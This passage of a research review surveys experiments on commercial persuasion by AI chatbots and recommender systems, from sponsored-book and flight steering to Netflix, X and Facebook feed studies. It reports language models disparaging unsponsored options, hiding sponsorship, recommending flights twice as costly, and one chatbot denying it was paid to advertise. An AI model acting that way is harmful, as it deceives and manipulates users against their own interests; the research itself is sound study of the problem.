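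The models also made the alternatives less attractive. They attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model made heavier use of caveats and flat descriptions, and next most likely when it did more to match the sponsored book to them. Praise was so common that the researchers couldn't estimate its effect. These links may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation. For example, a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have told the model more that it could use to promote it.

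If disparaging the alternatives does affect what people choose, it helps explain why a "Sponsored" label is weak protection. The label warns readers about the sponsored book, but much of the steering may be in the descriptions of the other books, which have no label.

Concealment made the models less effective. They used personal appeals about half as often, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. Part of that change came directly from the researchers' instruction to keep all the descriptions to a similar length. Even so, 41% of the people exposed to concealed persuasion chose a sponsored book, and people in this group were barely more likely to report bias than those who had used the search page.

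### Why labels did so little

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Only 22% of the persuasion group reported bias, but 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues combine the two answers into one accuracy score, which is zero for anyone who reported no bias. The score was 17.9% for persuasion, 9.5% for concealed persuasion and 35.1% for persuasion with labels, compared with 2.9% for search and 3.6% for chat placement. Someone in the labelled group who had read the warning and seen the label could reasonably report no bias, because the system had disclosed what it was doing. The group's score therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of people missed the labels.

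People's choices are better evidence. With the warning and labels, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Plausible effects range from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may offer some protection, but they clearly didn't remove most of the chatbot's influence. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the two groups took part in separate experiments in January and February 2026. In a few cases, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

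A less prominent label can fail earlier, because people don't see it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred people's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a diet and exercise plan that recommended a particular calorie-counting app. In the 2024 experiment, 179 people used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters, thinking the study was about its personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements in answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

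About half the people who had the link didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. In the groups with advertisements, most people noticed the brand names, but many thought they were ordinary suggestions, and some thought the links were references. Those who objected tended to complain to the chatbot. About 18 people asked it about the advertising, often telling it to leave the products out. GPT-4o usually did so, while the older GPT-3.5 struggled. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no. Tang and colleagues suggest letting users control advertising through the conversation, which is sensible because people already tried to do that.

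Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful when its responses contained hidden advertisements than when they contained none. Each version had only about 30 users, so that ranking is uncertain. Participants also had nothing to buy, and the evidence that the advertisements influenced them comes mostly from their own accounts. The study therefore helps show whether people notice advertising in a chatbot, but it provides little evidence of how much that advertising sells.

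These experiments suggest that a label works only if people see it, understand that it applies to the whole answer, and then discount the advice. Many people miss small labels. Werner and colleagues' results suggest that discounting the advice is also difficult, since people who had noticed the steering still followed it. Whether people notice steering may also depend on the tactic. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study of 34 people, found that participants readily spotted commercial bias but often accepted flattery as normal chatbot behaviour.

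### Did people want the books they chose?

Participants in the book experiment could keep their book or exchange it for $1. About a third of each group kept it, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those who had only gone along with it should have been more likely to take the money.

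Another explanation is that most participants didn't care much which book they got. Roughly two-thirds gave up a book with a typical price of $7 for a single dollar. Someone with so little at stake may follow any confident suggestion, and persuasion might work less well on a buyer spending $700 or one who has wanted a particular book for months. The offer is also a coarse measure of valuation. In the song experiments, an extra star raised offers by only a few cents, and a single choice between a book and a dollar could easily miss an effect that small. People in the persuasion group kept their books 7 percentage points more often than those in the chat placement group, so a modest rise in valuation is still possible.

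The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by 1.2 points with search, where the fall could be due to chance. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after unlabelled persuasion, 26, or about one in six, switched to the money, while 5 people in that group switched from the money to the book. Most people stood by their choice, but a minority valued the book less once they knew how they had come to choose it.

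The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues conclude that those people learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, which seems right. The explanation may also have affected them because it described the experiment as a study of manipulation, a word likely to annoy people whatever they had chosen.

### Spending more on clothes

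People in the book experiment weren't spending their own money. A laboratory study that Zac and Gal describe on the website ProMarket came closer to a real purchase. They gave each of 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items within the budget.

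People who used chatbots spent more than those who searched, by an average of just over €1, or about 7% of the budget, with the steering version. The steering was sometimes obvious. The chatbot asked one person shopping for a black T-shirt whether they wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium", and told another that a better shirt might save money in the long run.

Participants who used the chatbots spent more, but the items they bought didn't have better Amazon ratings. This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because ratings of cheap clothes usually vary little and can be biased. Participants spent more even though they trusted the chatbots less than people trusted ordinary search and found the task harder, so distrusting a chatbot may not stop people from spending more when they use it.

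Spending also rose with the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which had no instructions to upsell. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the chatbots favouring well-known brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's search favours best-sellers. With around 66 people in each group, these smaller increases are less certain than the one for the steering version.

### When the sponsored option costs twice as much

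In the book experiment, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. A sponsored book could still be worse for a reader than the one they would have picked alone, because a random book from a list of five is usually not that reader's favourite. But the experiment didn't test whether a model would recommend an option that was plainly worse for the buyer.

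Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with 23 models and no human buyers. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, suggested but did not require favouring airlines that paid the site a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much.

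Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages implied a well-paid job and 49% of those whose messages implied a badly paid one. The large differences between models show that they don't inevitably comply with the suggestion. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to the ones people use now.

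In another test, the user asked to book a specific flight that wasn't sponsored. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative, and about 65% of those mentions didn't disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a rule against lying would not have caught this behavior.

Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when instructed to put the customer first. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests. An operator would need to test such an instruction before relying on it.

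### Asking for a comparison table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with ten open models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. To test what users could do for themselves, the researchers added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

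| Request added to the message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

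Asking for a table reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations to at most 1% in eleven of the models and 8% in the other. This worked better than an instruction from the operator. GPT-4o still recommended the expensive flight 26% of the time when the system prompt told it to serve only the customer.

However, the successful request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table alone, so most of the benefit may have come from giving the model a clear rule. Such a rule is easy to write for two similar flights with very different prices but much harder to write for novels, because no single number predicts which one a reader will enjoy.

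The test also gave the user an advantage that real buyers may lack, because the message already contained both flights and the model couldn't leave the cheaper one out of the table. A shopping chatbot normally finds the products itself, and a table wouldn't help if it listed only sponsored ones. The operator could also write a system prompt to resist requests for a table, which the researchers didn't try. Still, asking for a table is easy, and it seems a good habit when the options are known and the price matters most.

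These rates were difficult to measure. Another language model judged which flight each reply recommended. For the same replies from the open models, the sponsored rate without any added request ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model judged them. The rate for the table stayed between 1% and 2%. The conclusion that the request works is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how often the models favour sponsors without it.

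Maier and colleagues also tested a case where a table would be little use because the user wasn't comparing options. They instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models mentioned one of the lenders or this type of loan in all 200 replies, and the open models did in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted every such mention as promotion, so a warning against the loans would also count. They estimated that such mistakes were rare, but they had checked only 30 replies. In the original study, Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71% for GPT-5.1.

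### From one purchase to lasting tastes

Nobody has yet combined the two main findings in one experiment. Wu and colleagues showed that models will recommend a much worse deal, and Salvi and colleagues showed that people often follow a model's recommendation when the options are about equally good. These findings don't show that people would pay twice as much for a flight because a chatbot suggested it, since prices are easy to compare and many buyers would look elsewhere. The clothing experiment came closest to testing this and found a much smaller effect, about a euro.

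The experiments also depended on written instructions. In the book experiment, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people strongly and told it that participants had agreed to deception. A commercial chatbot might have milder instructions or none, and its operator has a reputation to protect. But a company could also go further than the researchers by recording which descriptions lead to sales and training the model to write more like them, much as shops already use sales to adjust their rankings. None of the models in these experiments had been trained on sales. The results therefore are not an estimate of what current products do or an upper limit on what they could do.

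Each experiment lasted a single session, so the changes were mainly in people's choices. Salvi and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to read, within a month, the book they had chosen. The average was between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 in every group, but the researchers didn't check whether participants read the book or whether the persuasion affected which books they later chose without a chatbot.

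## Field experiments in shops and streaming services

Experiments on working services can follow customers for weeks or months while they spend their own time and money.

These experiments need random assignment because a good recommender often suggests things people would have chosen anyway. Someone who has seen every film by a director may play the new one even if it isn't at the top of the screen. At Netflix, a member who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average member who isn't. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated that 51.3% of that gap exists because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch. Another 6.8% is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average member, and the remaining 41.9% is the extra effect on the members the system targets.

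Suppose an average member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title without a recommendation. By these estimates, recommending it to that member would raise the chance to 3 in 1,000. A targeted member would have a chance of about 16 in 1,000 without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it. Comparing 30 with 1 would credit the recommendation with 29 extra viewings per thousand, when the true number is about 14. (This is only a rough illustration, because the estimates are averages over many titles.)

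### How much recommendations add to viewing

Zielnicki and colleagues built a model from the viewing of two million American Netflix members and used it to estimate how much people would watch if Netflix replaced its current recommender. In the simulations, viewing fell by 16% with random titles, 12% with the most popular titles and 4% with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier.

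The model's main weakness is that it relies on records of ordinary use. It assumes that differences in what members saw were effectively random after accounting for the data the system had on them. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more or less prominent. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the measured switching. This is good support for its predictions about modest changes, but replacing every recommendation with a random title is a much bigger change, and members might respond by getting better at searching or by cancelling their subscriptions.

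The estimates also don't measure how much members benefit from recommendations. Members pay a flat fee, so their value for one more film can't be inferred from a price, and watching more isn't always better for them. There is also no score for an evening of television comparable to the earnings in the quiz markets of Bohren and colleagues. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to put a precise value on the benefit to users because their model doesn't specify why a recommendation makes people watch.

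Netflix has also tested improvements to its recommender in an experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). For 60 days in early 2025, some subscribers kept the initial version of the recommender while others received each improvement as the company released it. The improvements increased both viewing and the share of viewing that began with a recommendation. They also shifted viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

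According to the researchers, a recommender recommends hits when it has too little evidence that a member would prefer something else. Better software needs less evidence to recommend other titles. Moderately popular titles gain most because they have enough viewers for the software to learn from, while obscure titles still have too few.

This explanation assumes that members' tastes stayed the same. The experiment didn't test this by showing both groups a neutral selection of titles afterwards. Giving both groups the same recommendation software wouldn't be enough to test it, because the software would use their different viewing histories.

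### Prices and slots on a video-on-demand service

Customers of a video-on-demand service pay for each film, so researchers can see how placement affects what they will pay. *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a half-year experiment with a telecommunications company and more than 600,000 households. The company added a "Good Deals" menu to its television service. Each month, every household saw 15 films there, drawn at random from that month's 45 and arranged in random order from left to right. The leftmost slots were the most prominent, because people in that country read from left to right and the cursor started there. The company also randomly assigned households to pay either the usual prices or prices that were 25% lower on average.

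Households were less sensitive to the prices of films in the first two slots. For each 1% rise in price, subscribers to the premium service bought about 0.23% fewer films from those slots and 0.30% fewer from the others. For standard subscribers, the falls were 0.69% and 0.76%. The researchers found the difference between slots mainly for popular, highly rated and recent films.

The households bought only 2,238 films from the menu, so the evidence is thinner than the number of households suggests. When the researchers counted the first three or more slots as prominent, they could no longer detect the difference. It is also unclear whether people valued a film more because it came first or bought it without looking further along the row for a cheaper one.

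Zhang and colleagues use a model to show how a company could exploit the difference. The number of rentals $d$ depends on the price $p$:

$$\ln d=\alpha+(\beta_0+\beta_1 s)\ln p$$

Here $s$ is 1 in the prominent slot and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the overall level of demand. $\beta_0$ is negative because higher prices reduce sales, and $\beta_1$ is positive because they reduce sales less in the prominent slot.

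Suppose $\alpha=0$, $\beta_0=-3$ and $\beta_1=1$, and the company has two films that cost it $0.90 and $1.15 per rental. The most profitable price for each film is then twice its cost in the prominent slot and one and a half times its cost in the other. The last two columns of the table give totals for both films, in dollars per potential customer.

| Film in the prominent slot | Its price | Price of the other film | Profit | Consumer surplus |
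|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the company $0.90 | $1.80 | $1.73 | 0.390 | 0.724 |
| Costs the company $1.15 | $2.30 | $1.35 | 0.400 | 0.709 |

The company earns almost 3% more by promoting the costlier film, and its customers lose 2% of their surplus. In the example, this conflict arises only if both films cost the company between about $0.89 and $1.19. If both cost less than $0.89 or both cost more than $1.19, the same arrangement is best for both the company and its customers. If $\beta_1$ were zero, the slots would be equivalent, so the company couldn't gain from the order of the films.

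The researchers then used their measurements and the model to simulate different ways of ordering the films in 1,000 random sets of 15. On average, the most profitable order gave customers 8.44% less surplus than the best order for them, and in the worst case 28.7% less. Under the most profitable order, surplus and profit combined were on average only 2.07% below their maximum, so most of what customers lost went to the company.

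No company is likely to use the order that is best for customers, so the researchers also compared the most profitable order with some common ones. The most profitable order gave customers at least as much surplus as matching films to their favourite genre, or putting the best-selling, most-rated or highest-rated films first. A shop could therefore switch from a best-seller list to ranking by profit without making customers worse off, even though a better order for them exists.

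The exact percentages deserve caution because the model's pricing formulas require sales to fall by more than 1% for each 1% rise in price, and the measured falls were all smaller. When demand is this insensitive to price, the formula gives an infinite consumer surplus unless the calculation stops at some maximum price. Any finite loss therefore depends on an extra assumption as well as on the experiment. The researchers checked that their comparison with the common lists also held when demand was more sensitive to price.

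### Why the slot effect faded

The difference in price sensitivity appeared in the first four months of the experiment and then faded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers learned that the films in the best slots weren't always good. A one-month trial would have shown the effect but not that it was temporary. If the slots had changed people's tastes, some of the effect should have lasted even after customers stopped trusting the order. But with so few sales, it is hard to tell learning from other explanations, such as the menu losing its novelty.

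Customers may also find it harder to notice that a commercial system is steering them. This experiment placed films at random, so poor ones regularly came first. A company could instead promote the more profitable of two films that seem about equally good, which would make customers less suspicious. New customers would also have no experience with the system.

The researchers looked for changes in taste by counting "likes", which only premium subscribers could give. A film's slot had no detectable effect on likes, which the researchers took as some evidence that preferences had stayed the same. This evidence is weak because the estimate for the first two slots is so imprecise that likes could have fallen by more than half or doubled. A like also records what someone thought of one film, not what they later choose without the menu.

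### What people believe about films they haven't seen

A recommendation can work by making someone notice a film or by telling them that they would enjoy it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. From each group, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that it could only ask about in a survey, and one for which it would do neither. Because the choice was random, the three sets of films should have suited the user equally well.

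The survey showed a film's title and poster. It asked users who hadn't seen the film what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. This made them notice the film without telling them that the site recommended it. The main analysis covers 1,006 people over about six months in 2021.

The researchers measured viewing in two ways. The first measure counted every film a user rated during the experiment. The second was stricter and counted a film only if there was better evidence that the user had watched it recently, such as an approximate viewing date.

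| Condition | Watched, by ratings | Watched, by the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Could be recommended | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Being noticed added 0.2 percentage points by the stricter measure, and being recommended added another 1.8, while the two effects were nearly equal by the other measure. The stricter measure is more believable because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen long before. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers.

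However, a survey exposes users to a film only weakly. A recommended film appeared on the home page, where users could click on it, and could stay there for several visits, so some of the 1.8 points may come from more or better exposure. Recommendation also raised the chance that users opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while the survey had no such effect. This is good evidence that recommendations lead people to look for information, although the survey offered no link to click.

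The effect on beliefs was small. On average, a recommendation didn't make people surer of their expected rating or bring it closer to the site's prediction. Among the most uncertain people, it moved the expected rating about a twentieth of a star closer to the prediction. An extra star of expected rating was associated with only about one percentage point more viewing, so a shift that small can't explain the increase in viewing. But the researchers could measure a change in belief only if the user still hadn't watched the film, and the people whose beliefs changed most had probably already watched it.

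### Whether a changed belief is a changed preference

Correcting a mistaken belief about a film can change what someone chooses and how much they value the film before watching it, without changing their taste. The shifts in belief on MovieLens are therefore not evidence that anyone's taste changed.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, point out that data on beliefs, unlike viewing records, can be used to distinguish people who avoid a film because they are unsure about it from people who know they dislike that kind of film. They also explain that an accurate prediction may be useless, because recommending a film doesn't help someone who would have picked it anyway.

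Steering can harm people by changing their beliefs, even if their tastes stay the same. For example, a service that earned more from one film could exaggerate how much each viewer would like it. MovieLens had no such motive, so the experiment is better evidence of how recommendations work than of how companies use them.

Changes in belief can also look like changes in taste. The MovieLens researchers found evidence that watching a film made people less uncertain about similar ones, but that receiving a recommendation alone did not. Someone who watches a recommended Danish crime drama may therefore choose several more simply because they have a better idea of what to expect.

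### What a recommender learned from a one-week campaign

When people behave differently after a recommendation stops, the recommender may be the cause, even if the people themselves haven't changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied this on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, its software added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

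The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 users, the group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, the group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Its overall use was about 1% higher for six weeks after the bonus ended, then became indistinguishable from the control group's.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the system new information about people's tastes. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it collected little data that could correct the error. The bonus led it to show them one. When people responded well, the system updated its estimates of their tastes and chose better videos for them from then on.

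The composition of the feed supports this account. After the campaign, a larger share of recommendations went to the kinds of video that celebrity fans had tended to watch before it, such as games and anime. The campaign's change to the short-video feed didn't affect live broadcasts, and the time people spent on them stayed the same. If people had simply become fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more live broadcasts too.

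But the changes in the feed were small. The share of games rose from 3.9% to about 4.1%, and the share of celebrity videos rose by about a hundredth of a percentage point in the weeks after the campaign. Such shifts seem unlikely to have produced so much extra late-night use. The researchers suggest that the system also got better at picking particular videos within each category. In almost every category, users did become more likely to watch what it showed them. That would also happen if users had become keener on short videos, which the researchers acknowledge they can't fully rule out.

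The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 18% of the group with the bonus saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole difference in late-night use came from the people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, a single video under 30 seconds long nearly doubled their late-night use that week.

To find out whether the recommender or its users had changed, the platform could run a similar campaign and hide the responses of half the recipients from the recommender. If the extra use persisted only among recipients whose responses were not hidden, the recommender's learning would be the cause. If it persisted in both groups, something about the users would have changed.

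## Field experiments on social media feeds and political attitudes

Of the effects recommender systems have that outlast a session, changes in political attitudes are the best measured. Survey researchers have standard questions for these attitudes, and the questions are about the world outside the app, such as the war in Ukraine, rather than about how people rate posts.

Political attitudes combine preferences and beliefs. How much priority a person gives to immigration mostly reflects what they value. The view that prosecutors have treated a politician unfairly is largely a belief, and new information can change it without changing the person's values.

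Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X's users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed that showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without the company's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. When they joined in July, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid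 them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The second survey was completed by 4,965 people.

This amounts to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed had to switch it off. The table gives the averages for some of the main outcomes.

| Feed before → during the experiment | Republican share of policy priorities | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view | Followed a conservative account |
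|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

The researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Costa calls changes of this size small but meaningful in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from the lead author's university. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

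Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer to shift. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect, while Democrats barely changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

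### Why switching off might do nothing

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The feeds differed more in their sources than in their political leaning. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists accounted for 21.5% and 27.3%, respectively.

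The algorithm also changed which accounts people followed. Those who switched it on went on to follow more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feed also shows posts from newly followed accounts. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds available to people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on that feed.

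Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who already used it had presumably followed such accounts long before, so their chronological feeds were full of posts from the same accounts. In the small group whose feeds the researchers could check, switching it off increased the number of posts from news organisations but did not significantly change the amount of conservative content.

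The evidence on following is thinner than the evidence on attitudes, because the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. Among those 556, switching on the algorithm raised the share following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, whereas anti-Zelensky views rose by 7.4 points in the wider group. New follows can therefore hardly explain the whole shift. Much of it probably came from posts the algorithm itself supplied, which would stop when someone switched it off.

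It is also unclear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it promoted whatever was most engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same kind of ranking could push users in a different direction in another country. X has changed its ranking code since 2023, so the result may not describe its current feed.

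### How firm the asymmetry is

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ. If switching off were the mirror image of switching on, it would have lowered the index by 0.12, and the two estimates would add up to about zero. They actually add up to 0.141. Using the standard errors that the published P values imply, the sum lies

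$$z=\frac{0.124+0.017}{\sqrt{0.043^2+0.023^2}}\approx 2.9$$

standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the difference is less certain. The data rule out a fall of more than about 0.03 from switching off, but if the true effect of switching on is near the bottom of its range, at 0.04, the two effects could be nearly symmetrical.

Imperfect compliance doesn't explain the difference either. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and measured compliance was 89% among those who ran the browser extension. Even if lapses had halved the effect of switching off, a true fall of 0.12 would have appeared as 0.06, still outside the plausible range.

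A more serious problem is that the two groups were self-selected. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately switched to it. They were slightly older and more likely to have been to college and to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But someone who wants control over their feed may also react differently to an algorithm's choices, and questions about age and education wouldn't reveal that. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this.

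The averages in the table fit the persistence explanation well. People who switched the algorithm on ended up close to people who had used it all along, and people who switched it off stayed close to them. Only those who remained on the chronological feed differed, so the main result depends heavily on this one group of about 600 people. The researchers first asked about policies and current events in the second survey, so they can't check whether this group already held different views in July. Random assignment makes a large initial difference unlikely, and adjusting for party affiliation and other characteristics hardly changed the estimates.

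The experiment also had no group that switched the algorithm on and then off again, and people answered the second survey while still on their assigned feeds. Nature Asia's report that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed" therefore goes further than the design supports. Existing users' views didn't revert within seven weeks of switching the algorithm off, but the 
idea that the algorithm had shaped those views is an inference from the group that switched it on.

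### Whether a new follow is a new preference

Following an account can affect what a person sees long after they decide to follow it. If someone follows an activist in August after seeing one striking post, a chronological feed will still show them everything the activist writes in October. Their list of followed accounts can stay changed just because they never revisit it.

The person could unfollow the activist at any time, so continuing to follow is some evidence that they like the account. But they may have always liked that kind of commentary and not known about the activist, in which case the algorithm helped them find something that suited an existing taste. The changes in policy priorities are better evidence of a preference shift than the changes in whom people follow, though people who read more about crime may also rank it higher because they now believe there is more of it.

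Researchers could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on for a few months, switching it off, and then restoring the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the participants. If only that half returned to its earlier views, continued exposure to the new accounts had been sustaining the change. If neither half did, the new views had lasted without that exposure.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

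The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when outside academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not censor the findings. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the project's independent observer called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

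Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, which implies a drop of about a fifth. The switch did not significantly change affective polarisation, disagreement on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

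One possible reason is that the chronological feed changed several things at once. On Facebook, it increased political content by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, but reduced uncivil posts by 43%. If some of these changes make people more hostile and others make them less so, their effects could cancel out.

A second experiment tested the effect of echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. Participants saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. In a third experiment, removing reshared posts cut the political news people saw by more than half. They learned less about the news, but their polarisation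 stayed the same. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

Critics offered an early version of the persistence argument. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal company documents, said that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, whose posts would also fill a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She also noted that Meta had by then introduced some of its most aggressive election safeguards, so the algorithm that participants left may have been unusually mild.

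### Moving particular posts up or down

Switching people to a chronological feed is an imprecise way to test what an algorithm does, because it changes almost everything on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied only people's exposure to hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model scored every political post on eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones at random positions for others.

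The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers altered feeds only during the last seven days. The day after the experiment ended, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so not many of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

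Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, by up to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The change in feelings about the other party lasted at least a day longer, and the researchers didn't test beyond that.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar experiment for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, using a browser extension that altered Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on desktop computers. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. Another inserted articles from 95 news organisations with varied politics. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the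 two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Promoting constructive posts and inserting news articles reduced polarisation the most, by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

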